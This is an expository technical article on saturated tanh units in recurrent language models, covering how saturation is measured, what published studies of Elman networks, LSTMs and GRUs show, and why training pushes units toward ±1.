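# Saturated tanh units in recurrent language models: the binary-like hidden state, how it can be explained, and how much it can store

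## The tanh unit, the hidden state and what saturation means

Recurrent neural networks were the usual way to build neural language models until transformers displaced them in the late 2010s. A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a record of what it has read in a list of numbers called the hidden state. In the simplest kind, each of these numbers is the output of a unit that applies the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, an S-shaped function whose values lie between -1 and 1. Training often drives many of these outputs close to -1 or 1. Researchers call such units saturated, and a hidden state full of them resembles a string of bits.

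### How a recurrent language model reads text

A language model predicts the next symbol of a text from the symbols before it. The symbols can be words, as in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017), or single characters, as in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015). The character version is easier to follow. The text of *War and Peace*, one of those that Karpathy and colleagues used, contains 87 distinct characters. Each character enters the network as a vector of 87 entries, with a 1 in the position for that character and 0 everywhere else. The network combines this vector with the hidden state from the previous step to produce a new hidden state. An output matrix turns the new hidden state into 87 scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating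 each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss at that step is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the character that came next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

The Elman network, which takes its name from Jeffrey Elman's work of 1990, has the plainest update rule:

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)

Here x_t is the input vector at step t, h_{t-1} is the old hidden state and h_t is the new one. W and U are matrices of weights, b is a vector of constants (the biases), and tanh acts on each entry separately. The weighted sum inside the brackets is the pre-activation. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) concentrates on this network because it is the easiest to analyse and more elaborate designs contain it as a special case. The network's prediction depends on the past only through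 h_t, so the model cannot recover any information that h_t has lost.

In a toy network of three units, the first unit has recurrent weights of 1.5, -1.2 and 0.5 and a bias of -0.05. Because x_t contains a single 1, the product W x_t gives each unit only its weight for the current character, which for this unit is 0.4. If the old hidden state is (0.9, -1.0, 0.2), the recurrent weights contribute 1.35, 1.2 and 0.1. The pre-activation is then 3.0, and the new output is tanh(3.0), or 0.995. If the next character is a quotation mark with an input weight of -5.5, and the other two units have not changed, the pre-activation falls to about -2.76. The output falls to -0.992, so the unit has moved from one end of its range to the other in a single step.

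### The slope of tanh, and where saturation begins

The slope of tanh at a unit's pre-activation determines how strongly the unit responds to a small change in that pre-activation. The slope equals 1 - h², so it can be computed from the unit's output h alone. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) notes that it is always above 0 and never more than 1.

| Pre-activation | Output h | Slope 1 - h² |
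|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

Negative pre-activations give the same outputs with a minus sign and the same slopes. The slope falls steeply as the pre-activation moves away from zero. At a pre-activation of 3, the unit passes on about a hundredth of any small disturbance from the input or another unit. A small change in old unit j alters new unit i at the rate (1 - h_i²) U_ij, where h_i is the new output of unit i, so even a large weight U_ij has little effect while unit i is near an extreme. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) illustrates this with an Elman network that receives random noise in its pre-activations. Near the middle of the range, a little noise makes the output very uncertain, whereas a saturated unit absorbs it. A large enough change can still move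 a saturated unit, as in the toy example, where the quotation mark shifted the pre-activation by nearly 6.

A unit is saturated when its output is so close to an extreme of its range that small changes in the pre-activation barely alter it. The usual way to measure this is to pick a threshold, such as 0.9, and count a unit as saturated at a given step if the absolute value of its output exceeds the threshold. A network's level of saturation is the share of outputs that are saturated, across all units and all steps of some text.

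Tanh has no natural saturation threshold, because its slope reaches zero only in the limit. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) calls this soft saturation and distinguishes it from hard saturation, where the slope is exactly zero beyond some point. Any cutoff for tanh is therefore a choice, and published choices vary widely. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), which studies networks that learn tasks one after another, counts a unit as saturated in one experiment when its slope is below 0.001. For tanh, that means an output beyond about 0.9995 and a pre-activation beyond 4.1. An output threshold of 0.9 requires only a pre-activation beyond 1.47.

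The measured share of saturated outputs depends heavily on the criterion. If a layer's pre-activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, 46% of its outputs are saturated at a threshold of 0.9, 19% at 0.99, and 4% under the slope criterion. A saturation percentage is therefore almost meaningless without its threshold, and percentages based on different thresholds can't be compared.

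Averaging over units gives a measure of saturation that needs no threshold. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026), which applies neural networks to particle physics, defines a layer's saturation as the mean of tanh² over its units. This is 0 when all units are in the linear middle and approaches 1 when all are at the extremes. However, the mean doesn't distinguish a layer with half its units at 0 and half at ±1 from a layer in which every unit outputs 0.71. Both score about 0.5, but only the first has units that resemble bits.

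"Saturation" is also used in senses that have little to do with a unit's measured output. When Ming and colleagues write that the memory of a plain recurrent network has "significantly higher saturation" than that of a gated one, they appear to mean the strength of the colours in their display, which encode how much each unit changes on average in response to a word. In theoretical work, a saturated network is a limiting case. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) multiplies all the weights of a network by a factor that grows without bound. In the limit, every tanh becomes a step between -1 and 1, and a finite-state machine can imitate the hidden state. A trained network never reaches this limit, but the limit is a useful approximation to a trained network with many saturated units.

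### Gated networks: two kinds of squashing

Most recurrent language models of practical importance were gated networks rather than Elman networks. A gate is a unit whose output, between 0 and 1, multiplies another signal and so lets it through or blocks it. Gates apply the sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(-a)), instead of the tanh used in Elman units. The two standard gated designs are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). In the table, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and each W, U and b with its own subscript is a separate set of weights.

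| Network | Quantity | Update | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | forget gate | f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) | sigmoid |
| LSTM | input gate | i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) | sigmoid |
| LSTM | output gate | o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) | sigmoid |
| LSTM | candidate | g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) | tanh |
| LSTM | cell state | c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ g_t | none |
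| LSTM | hidden state | h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) | tanh, then a gate |
| GRU | update gate | z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) | sigmoid |
| GRU | reset gate | r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r) | sigmoid |
| GRU | candidate | u_t = tanh(W_u x_t + U_u (r_t ⊙ h_{t-1}) + b_u) | tanh |
| GRU | hidden state | h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) ⊙ u_t | none (a weighted average) |

The GRU's last line differs between papers. Merrill and colleagues use the form shown here, in which an update gate near 1 keeps the old state. In Karpathy and colleagues' form, a gate near 1 replaces it.

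The LSTM has a second memory, the cell state, which is not bounded by a squashing function. Each step can add or subtract up to 1, so over many steps a cell can grow well past 1 and work as a counter. The hidden state is the tanh of the cell state multiplied by the output gate, which makes its saturation harder to interpret than an Elman unit's. A hidden unit is near ±1 only if its output gate is open and its cell is far from zero. Even with the gate fully open, a cell at 1 gives an output of only 0.762. If the gate is nearly shut, the output is near 0 however large the cell is, so a saturated gate can produce an unsaturated hidden unit.

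Karpathy and colleagues call a gate "left-saturated" if its value is below 0.1 and "right-saturated" if it is above 0.9. These limits are looser than a threshold of 0.9 on a tanh unit. The sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh, σ(a) = (1 + tanh(a/2))/2, so a gate value of 0.9 corresponds to a tanh output of 0.8. To match a tanh threshold of 0.9, the gate limits would have to be 0.05 and 0.95. A finding that an LSTM's gates are mostly saturated therefore concerns different units, on a different scale, from the claim that a hidden state is nearly binary.

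### Stuck units and switching units

Two very different hidden states can have the same high saturation, measured as the percentage of outputs beyond ±0.9. In one, each unit moves between -1 and +1 as the model reads the text. In the other, each unit settled at one extreme during training and stays there whatever the text.

A stuck unit holds no information about the text, because its value is the same for every text. It still adds a fixed amount to the pre-activation of every unit it feeds, as a bias does. *Understanding Two-Layer Neural Networks with Smooth Activation Functions* (2025) describes a small tanh network, fitted to a sine curve, in which two hidden units stay near +1 over the whole input range and two stay near -1. These four units supply the constant term of the fitted function. An Elman network already has biases, so one could delete a stuck unit and add its contribution to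 b without changing the network's output. In other networks, stuck units are plainly a fault. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) describes units that saturate for essentially all inputs in a network that replaces tanh with a straight line clipped at -1 and 1. The problem is worse when the range has a limit on both sides, and the paper's remedy is to add a penalty on saturation to the training loss.

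For a switching unit there is a measure of how much it can tell. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a unit is near +1 for a share q of the time and near -1 for the rest, its sign can carry at most

-q log2 q - (1 - q) log2(1 - q)

bits at any one step. That is 1 bit when q is one half, 0.47 when q is 0.9, 0.08 when q is 0.99, and 0 when the unit is stuck. A unit that switches on only for a rare event, say the inside of a footnote, falls near the bottom of this scale, although what it carries may be just what the next prediction needs. Nor do the bits of several units simply add up. Two units that always flip together carry one bit between them.

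Stuck units can be told from switching ones by recording how often each unit saturates at each end, which takes only slightly more work than recording the overall percentage. Karpathy and colleagues plotted LSTM gates this way, with the fraction of time each gate was left-saturated on one axis and the fraction it was right-saturated on the other. The same plot for tanh units would put stuck units at the far end of one axis, and units that split their time evenly between the two extremes halfway along both. "Stuck" would still describe a unit only on the text tested, since a unit that never switches on novels might do so when the model processes source code.

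### The sign vector and the two questions

If the units behave like bits, we should be able to discard everything about them except their signs. The sign vector s_t replaces each entry of h_t with +1 if the entry is positive and -1 otherwise. *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the idea in general form for feedforward image classifiers, which have no recurrence. Its decomposition of each output into a sign times a magnitude carries over directly. Since tanh preserves the sign of its input, the sign shows which side of a dividing plane the unit's inputs fall on, and the magnitude reflects how far they are from that plane.

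Any hidden state can be replaced by its sign vector, whether or not its units are saturated. An output of 0.02 and one of 0.999 both become +1. Saturation limits the error this introduces. With a threshold of 0.9, the output of a saturated unit changes by at most 0.1. But each unit in the next step takes a weighted sum of all these errors. In a network of 500 saturated units whose recurrent weights average 0.2 in absolute value, the errors could in principle shift a pre-activation by as much as 10, enough to flip the sign of almost any unit. In practice many of the errors should cancel, but how many has to be measured and can't be inferred from how close the outputs are to ±1.

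The natural test is to measure how much worse the model predicts. Language modellers report prediction error as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits per symbol. A model with a perplexity of 120 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 120 equally likely words. Ming and colleagues trained several networks on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They found a test perplexity of 119.9 for a plain recurrent network with two layers of 600 units, and 93.5 for an LSTM of the same shape. These perplexities correspond to 6.91 and 6.55 bits per word, so a gap that looks large in perplexity can be about a third of a bit. Perplexities per word and per character are not comparable.

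A nearly binary hidden state raises two questions. The first is whether the sign vector faithfully describes what the network computes, so that a person could list its bits, say what they stand for, and write down the rule that takes one pattern to the next. The second is how much the state can store. A vector of d signs has 2^d possible values and so holds at most d bits, whereas d numbers of p bits each could hold dp bits. It is not obvious whether a trained network that drifts towards ±1 loses this extra capacity or ever used it. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016) distinguishes state capacity, which is how much the units can hold about the text read so far, from parameter capacity, which is how much the weights can hold about the task. Saturation in the hidden state directly affects only state capacity. In an LSTM, state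 capacity also includes the cell state, which can keep a graded value even when the corresponding hidden unit shows only a sign.

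## How saturated trained recurrent language models are

Both questions assume that a trained language model has many saturated units, but few researchers have checked this. The direct evidence comes mainly from four studies. Karpathy and colleagues examined gates. *On Multiplicative Integration with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) plots the outputs of tanh units. Ming and colleagues measured how much units' values change when the model reads a given word. *How LSTM Encodes Syntax* (Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi, 2020) plots the gates, updates, cell states and hidden outputs of an LSTM.

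| Study | Network | Text | Quantity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy and colleagues | LSTM and GRU, three layers each | a novel and source code, by character | gates | below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
| Wu and colleagues | one layer of 2,048 tanh units, plain and multiplicative | Penn Treebank, by character | hidden outputs | none |
| Ming and colleagues | plain network and LSTM, two layers of 600 units each | Penn Treebank, by word | average change per word, in hidden outputs (plain) or cell states (LSTM) | none |
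| Shibata and colleagues | LSTM, one layer of 1,000 units | Wall Street Journal text, by word | gates, updates, cell states and hidden outputs | none, except ±0.9 in one test |

None of the four gives the percentage of tanh outputs that lie beyond a stated threshold.

### Hidden outputs in plain tanh networks

The most direct evidence is a histogram by Wu and colleagues, who trained a plain Elman-type network on Penn Treebank characters, ran it on validation text, and plotted the outputs of its 2,048 units over all time steps. Most outputs lay near -1 or 1. They called these outputs saturated but set no cutoff, so the result doesn't include an exact saturated fraction.

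They compared this network with one of their own design. An Elman unit adds the contribution of the current character, W x_t, to the contribution of the old hidden state, U h_{t-1}. Multiplicative Integration multiplies the two entry by entry. In its simplest form the update is

h_t = tanh(W x_t ⊙ U h_{t-1} + b)

and the version in most of their experiments also includes the two contributions separately, each with its own learned scaling. The multiplicative network had the same number of units, read the same text and used the same tanh, but most of its outputs lay near 0. So neither tanh nor English text makes saturation inevitable. A change in how a unit combines its inputs was enough to reverse the shape of the histogram.

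The unsaturated network was also the better language model. With all weights initialized between -0.02 and 0.02, Wu and colleagues report a test loss of 1.69 bits per character for the plain network and 1.39 for the multiplicative one. A multiplicative network with no squashing function reached 1.48. A network can therefore predict characters well without a nearly binary hidden state.

The plain network's poor score is also a reason to be cautious about its histogram. Its loss fell to 1.54 when the input weights started in a wider range, between -0.6 and 0.6, and an earlier plain recurrent network that Wu and colleagues list for comparison had reached 1.42 on the same corpus. The histogram appears to come from the narrow starting range, and so from a network that performed much worse than plain networks could. A better-trained network might be more or less saturated.

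The histogram also pools all the units, so it can't separate stuck units from switching ones. Indirect evidence on this comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that W x_t was much smaller than U h_{t-1} in these networks after training, so the old hidden state largely determined each pre-activation. A single character would then rarely flip a strongly saturated unit directly, the way the quotation mark did in the toy network earlier. It could still flip a unit whose pre-activation was close to zero, and that change could spread to other units at the next step, but how often this happened is unknown.

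Ming and colleagues offer some evidence against the idea that most units in their plain network were stuck. Their visualisation tool, RNNVis, colours each unit by its average change over all occurrences of a word in the test text. A stuck unit would be almost colourless, but the plain network's units were much more strongly coloured than the LSTM's.

A large response doesn't show that a unit was near ±1, because a unit that swings between -0.6 and 0.6 also has a large response without coming close to saturation. Only a change of more than 1 guarantees that a tanh output has switched sign, and Ming and colleagues don't report how many changes were that large. The average can also hide switching, because a word that pushes a unit up in some contexts and down in others may produce an average change near zero.

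The comparison with the LSTM also sets the tanh network's hidden outputs against the LSTM's cell states, which follow different update rules. A tanh output can change by almost 2 in a single step, while an LSTM cell with its forget gate fully open can change by at most 1, and does not change at all if its input gate is also closed. Some of the difference in colour would therefore appear even if the two networks were equally saturated.

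### Gates in LSTMs and GRUs

Karpathy and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs on *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel source code, but plotted saturation only for the LSTMs and GRUs. They plotted each gate separately on test text and did not report an overall saturation percentage.

In the second and third layers of the LSTM, many gates were close to 0 or 1 most of the time. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time. Karpathy and colleagues describe the corresponding cells as nearly perfect integrators, which add up their inputs and lose very little. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no cell discarded its past at every step. The output gates varied more with the text, and none was consistently open or shut.

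The threshold of 0.9 is too low to establish near-perfect memory by itself. A forget gate fixed at 0.9 would lose half of a stored value within seven characters. Karpathy and colleagues also found a cell that tracked whether the text was inside a quotation, and it worked on quotations of about 230 characters. To keep half of a value for that long without refreshing it, a forget gate would have to average about 0.997. Some gates were probably that close to 1, but they look the same as gates at 0.91 in a plot that uses a cutoff of 0.9.

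Karpathy and colleagues found that gates in the first layer spent much less time at either extreme than those in other layers. This held in all the models they examined, and they had no explanation for it. The first layer of the GRU showed a similar effect, with reset gates almost never above 0.9 and update gates rarely below 0.1. In their form of the GRU, an update gate near 0 keeps the old state, so this layer seldom kept its state intact. They suggest that it worked almost like a feedforward layer and made little use of its memory.

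These results do not establish whether the hidden state is nearly binary, because an open forget gate preserves whatever value the cell holds, whether 1, 0.3 or -4.2. One interpretable cell in the same study had graded values, starting high at the beginning of each line and decaying gradually with every character.

### Inside an LSTM trained on newspaper text

Shibata and colleagues looked more closely at what the LSTM's gates do to its memory. They trained a one-layer word model on the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank and plotted the distributions of the forget gate f_t, the update i_t ⊙ g_t added to the cell state, the cell state c_t and the hidden state h_t (in the notation of the previous section). Their LSTM differs slightly from the standard one because its gates also receive the previous cell state.

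| Quantity | Where the values cluster |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | 0 and 1, more often 1 |
| Update | -1, 0 and 1 |
| Cell state | whole numbers |
| Hidden output | 0, ±0.75 and ±1 |

The update is the product of the input gate, which was mostly near 0 or 1, and the tanh candidate, which was mostly near -1 or 1, so it usually fell near -1, 0 or 1. An LSTM in the saturated limit would have exactly these values. The candidate is the part of an LSTM most like an Elman unit, since both are the tanh of a weighted sum of the input and the old state. Its clustering near ±1 is therefore the best evidence, besides the histogram of Wu and colleagues, that tanh units saturate in models trained on text, although again no percentage is given.

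The cell state adds up these updates. If a cell starts at 0 and its forget gate stays near 1, each update raises the cell by one, lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged, so its values gather around whole numbers. Small departures from the extremes would soon blur this pattern. With a forget gate of 0.98, a cell at 1 drifts down to 0.82 after ten words. The peaks at whole numbers therefore suggest that many forget gates were closer to 1 than 0.98, or that the cells had received their last update only a few words earlier.

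The peaks in the hidden outputs at about ±0.75 come from cells near ±1 whose output gates are open, since the tanh of 1 is 0.76. The peaks near ±1 come from cells whose magnitude has reached 2 or more. A hidden unit in this LSTM thus has about five common values, and the middle three (near 0 and ±0.75) don't count as saturated at a threshold of 0.9. The hidden state was therefore not close to binary, even though the LSTM's updates were close to discrete. Replacing the hidden state with its sign vector would merge 0.75 with 1, and would turn values near 0 into +1 or -1 depending on small deviations.

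Shibata and colleagues also trained models on text with its grammatical structure marked by brackets, and these models used the whole-number cells to count. In a model that read only the brackets, one cell had a correlation of 0.997 with nesting depth. In a model that read both brackets and words, the best cell had a correlation of 0.998. As these models read a sentence, the cell's value changed in steps of roughly 1 and ended near -2 regardless of the sentence. The corresponding hidden output tracked the depth poorly, and in the model with words its absolute value was scattered between 0 and 1.

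When the brackets carried grammatical labels such as "verb phrase", no single cell gave the depth of one type of phrase so precisely. A weighted sum of cells did much better, with a correlation for verb phrases of 0.983 in the model that read only the labelled brackets and 0.995 in the model that also read words. The relationship was weaker in the model trained on plain text, as language models usually are. The evidence for precise counting is therefore stronger for text with marked structure than for plain newspaper prose.

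To test whether the near-discrete updates could be made fully discrete, Shibata and colleagues applied thresholds of ±0.9 to the update vector, which reduces each entry to one of three values. They then looked for the words whose average vectors were most similar to that of "her". With the original updates, the seven nearest words were "his", "my", "the", "its", "our", "your" and "their". After thresholding, the possessive ending "'s" replaced "our" in this list. They conclude that strict thresholding loses no important information.

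That is a weak test. Shibata and colleagues report results for only one word, "her", and the similarities of "its", "our", "your" and "their" to it were all between 0.25 and 0.26 on the original vectors. Averaging over a word's occurrences also restores some of the graded information that thresholding removes. If an entry is 1 in 60% of the occurrences of "her" and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.6. Most importantly, the test didn't involve running the network on the thresholded updates. Errors that don't disturb a list of similar words could still build up in the cell state from word to word and make the predictions worse. Measuring perplexity with the thresholds in place would have tested this, but Shibata and colleagues report no such measurement.

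They add that the clusters persist with other datasets and vector sizes, but give no figures for those cases. Their plots still show more of a trained LSTM than any gate statistics do, because they trace the discreteness from the gates through the updates to the cells, including where it weakens.

### Nonlinear recurrent models of 2025 and 2026

Interest in recurrent language models with tanh and sigmoid units has revived, and the new models are far larger than the old ones. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained modified GRUs and LSTMs with up to 7 billion parameters. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) described a tanh network whose hidden state is a matrix and used it in language models of up to the same size. The earlier xLSTM design includes the sLSTM, a component with a nonlinear recurrence and a vector state.

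A limited search found no saturation statistics for recurrent language models of this generation, though some may exist, particularly for the sLSTM. Findings from the older networks can't simply be applied to the other two, because their update rules differ.

In ParaRNN, each unit's recurrent weights connect it only to itself, which makes it practical to compute all the steps of a sequence in parallel. The LSTM version also ties the input gate to the forget gate:

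c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) ⊙ z_t

where z_t is the candidate. If the candidate uses tanh, as is usual, each cell is a weighted average of numbers between -1 and 1 and can never leave that range. It can't count in whole numbers as the cells of Shibata and colleagues did. If the hidden output is, as usual, a gate times the tanh of the cell, it can never exceed 0.762 in absolute value. At a threshold of 0.9 this network would have no saturated hidden outputs at all, however extreme its gates and candidates became.

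Danieli and colleagues restrict the GRU version differently, limiting the size of its recurrent weights to 0.5 to keep long computations stable. Because a GRU's state always lies between -1 and 1, the old state can contribute at most 0.5 to a candidate's pre-activation. A tanh candidate exceeds 0.9 only when its pre-activation is above 1.47, so it can still saturate, but only if the current input and the bias supply at least 0.97.

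M²RNN applies tanh to every entry of a matrix and then uses a forget gate to mix the result with the old state. A state entry can reach the extremes, though often slowly. If the forget gate stays at 0.9 and the tanh result stays at 1, an entry that starts at 0 needs 22 steps to pass 0.9. The tanh results could therefore be heavily saturated while the state holds many intermediate values.

Mishra and colleagues trained M²RNN to follow the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements, using sequences of 128 steps. It remained at least 99.5% accurate on sequences of up to 512 steps, and so did a GRU. A state that settles into a few well-separated values would explain this, but accuracy alone can't show that the values are well separated or near ±1.

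### How common saturation is

Near-binary gates are the best-supported finding, since two groups observed them in separate LSTMs, one character-level and the other word-level. However, Karpathy and colleagues found diffuse gates in the first layer, whereas Shibata and colleagues found sharply clustered gates in their LSTM's only layer. Being next to the input therefore isn't enough to keep gates away from their extremes. The difference might be due to the unit of text, the training, or the need for a single layer to also supply the predictions.

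The evidence for plain tanh networks is one histogram from one character model that predicted rather poorly. It shows that saturation can dominate the hidden state of a network trained on real text, but not that this is typical. The LSTM candidates make it more plausible that tanh units often saturate, while the multiplicative network is a clear counterexample. How common saturation is therefore depends on the network's design and on which quantity one measures.

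All of this direct evidence is at least six years old and comes from small models. The plain network of Wu and colleagues had about 4 million recurrent weights, while the largest ParaRNN models have nearly 7 billion parameters. Running a network once over unseen text, and counting separately how often each unit is near the top and the bottom of its range, would show how saturated that network is.

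## Why training pushes units toward their extremes

Recurrent weights usually start out small and random, so a tanh network has few saturated units before training. For example, the plain network of Wu and colleagues starts with weights between -0.02 and 0.02. Even if all 2,048 units of the previous hidden state were at ±1, these weights would put only about 0.5% of outputs beyond ±0.9. Something in training must therefore push units toward ±1.

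Researchers have proposed three causes. A unit may have to stay near an extreme to remember a bit for many steps, weights may simply grow during training, or noise may favour units that can tolerate it. More than one of these causes could operate in the same network, but they rest on different assumptions, and the evidence for them comes from different kinds of network and text.

### Latching

A unit latches when it stays at one of two stable values over many steps and so remembers a bit. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) showed that latching makes a network harder to train by gradient descent, and that the difficulty grows with how long the network has to hold information.

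A single unit with no input is enough to show why. Let its only connection be to itself, with weight w:

h_t = tanh(w h_{t-1})

If w is between 0 and 1, the output shrinks towards 0 from any starting point, so the starting value is lost. If w is greater than 1, two stable values appear, one on each side of 0. For w = 2 they are about +0.958 and -0.958, because tanh(2 × 0.958) is again 0.958. A unit that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.922, 0.951 and 0.956 in three steps. One that starts at 0.1 takes longer to reach the same value, and one that starts at -0.1 ends at -0.958. The unit therefore keeps only the sign of its starting value, but keeps it indefinitely.

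The slope of this update at a stable value is w(1 - h²), which is 0.166 for w = 2. A small disturbance therefore shrinks about sixfold at each step. After ten steps, about 1.6 × 10^-8 of it remains, so the stored bit is very robust to such disturbances.

The same number governs training. Suppose the loss at step 10 depends on what the unit stored at step 0. To learn from this, gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the stored value, which by the chain rule is

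∂L_10/∂h_0 = ∂L_10/∂h_10 × w(1 - h_1²) × w(1 - h_2²) × ... × w(1 - h_10²)

With the unit at 0.958 throughout, each of the ten factors is 0.166, so the training signal also shrinks to 1.6 × 10^-8 of its original size. This is the vanishing gradient problem. Robust storage and the vanishing gradient both mean that a small change in h_0 barely alters h_10, so no choice of w can damp the disturbances and still preserve the training signal.

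In a network of many units, each factor is the matrix of recurrent weights U with row i multiplied by 1 - h_i². *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* traces the difficulty to the product of these matrices. *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012) describes how the effects of distant steps become exponentially smaller than those of recent ones. In the one-unit example, the signal across one step is ten million times as strong as the signal across ten. The product can also grow, which makes gradients explode. *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) credits the 1994 paper with detailing both problems.

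A vanishing gradient alone doesn't show that a unit is storing anything. With w = 0.5, the gradient vanishes, but the unit also loses the bit. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) separates vanishing gradients from storage by using the most that a single step can stretch the distance between two hidden states. If every step brings all states closer together, the network may not be able to retain information indefinitely. A latch has to stretch distances somewhere. At w = 2, the slope is 2 in the middle of the range, which drives positive and negative values apart, and 0.166 at the stable values, which holds the unit near them.

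A latch needs two stable values, but they don't have to be near ±1, as the first row of this table shows. The last column gives the largest input of the opposite sign that the unit can receive at every step without flipping.

| Self-weight w | Stable values | Factor per step | Factor over ten steps | Opposing input withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 0.39 | 9 × 10^-5 | 0.21 |
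| 2 | ±0.958 | 0.166 | 1.6 × 10^-8 | 0.53 |
| 3 | ±0.995 | 0.03 | 7 × 10^-16 | 1.30 |

A unit with w = 1.1 latches at half of its range and passes on a usable training signal, but an opposing input of just over 0.02 eventually erases its bit. In a language model, every symbol between storing the bit and using it adds to the unit's pre-activation, often in the opposing direction. The argument for saturation therefore assumes that predicting text depends on information from many steps back, and that the symbols in between disturb the units that hold it. If both are true, a network that predicts well should have strong self-weights, or groups of units that support each other in the same way, and these lead to saturation.

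However, this describes where training should end up and doesn't explain how gradient descent gets there. Training could begin with weak latches that bridge a few steps and then strengthen them, but each increase in w weakens the long-range gradient signal that drives it. If latching were the only thing pushing units toward saturation, training might well stall before they became strongly saturated. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) identifies another obstacle. Even when gradients neither vanish nor explode, the loss becomes more sensitive to small weight changes as memory lengthens, because the same weights act at every step and the hidden state retains the effects of more steps.

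The most direct test on natural text comes from *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018), which compares ordinary networks with stable ones. In a stable network, each step brings any two hidden states closer together if they receive the same input, so the network can't latch indefinitely. Stable and unstable plain networks predicted words and characters about equally well, though there was a small gap between stable and unstable LSTMs. Plain networks therefore gained little or nothing from permanent latches, which weakens the premise that such latches help predict text.

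The result is a limited test of saturation. A stable network can still hold information for many steps. For example, if a difference shrinks by a factor of 0.99 per step, 37% of it remains after 100 steps. A stable network can also have saturated units, since large biases or input weights can push a unit to ±1 regardless of the old state. When the weights were unconstrained, training produced unstable networks, so something increased the recurrent weights even though performance did not depend on the increase.

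Gated networks provide better evidence of latching on text, although in them training saturates a gate rather than the state itself. An LSTM cell keeps its value by holding its forget gate near 1, as the quotation-tracking cell found by Karpathy and colleagues must have done. Each step back along the cell then multiplies the training signal by roughly the gate's value, so the signal fades as slowly as the stored value does. Any error in the cell fades just as slowly. The LSTM therefore makes long memories easier to learn but loses the latch's ability to correct errors.

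### Weight growth

In the latching explanation, units saturate because the task requires it. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) instead attributes saturation to how gradient descent changes weights over time. Its measurements are all from transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state, but its central theorem applies to any network.

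The theorem assumes that the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) grows without limit and that every weight grows at the same rate, up to a constant. After long training, the weights are then a fixed pattern multiplied by an ever larger number. The theorem also assumes that no entry of this pattern is zero. Under these assumptions, the network converges to its saturated limit. The proof is short because the saturated limit is defined by this kind of growth.

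For a tanh unit, the approach to the limit is fast. If a unit's pre-activation is a, multiplying it by any factor greater than 1 changes the output by less than

2/(e^(2|a|) + 1)

which is 0.036 when a is 2 and 0.005 when a is 3. Moderate growth is enough to saturate much of a layer. If pre-activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0, raising its standard deviation from 1 to 4 raises the share of outputs beyond ±0.9 from 14% to 71%.

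Merrill and colleagues examined 104 checkpoints from the training of T5-base, a transformer with 220 million parameters, and found that the norm of its weights grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. The norm grew faster in later layers but followed the same curve. The direction of the weights changed less and less from one checkpoint to the next, as the theorem requires. The norm also grew in smaller transformers, with 38 million parameters, that they trained on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

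A simple geometric account fits the square-root curve. If each update is at right angles to the current weight vector, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖θ_{t+1}‖² = ‖θ_t‖² + ‖δ_t‖²

where θ_t is the vector of weights and δ_t is the update. With updates of constant length, the squared norm rises by the same amount at every step and the norm rises as the square root of t. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, notes that a random walk would grow at the same rate. In T5, the cosine of the angle between update and weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell to nearly 0, which is close to a right angle. Had the updates pointed along the weights, the norm should have grown much faster than it did. On this account, weights grow because updates rarely point back towards the origin, even if larger weights do nothing for the predictions.

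Merrill and colleagues measured saturation by multiplying all the weights of a trained model by 1,000 and comparing its internal vectors with the original ones. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the final layer of T5 and of XLNet, another transformer, the similarity was at least 0.9. In RoBERTa it was 0.65 in the final layer and 0.94 one layer earlier. With random weights the similarity was near 0, except in T5. The small trained transformers reached 1.00.

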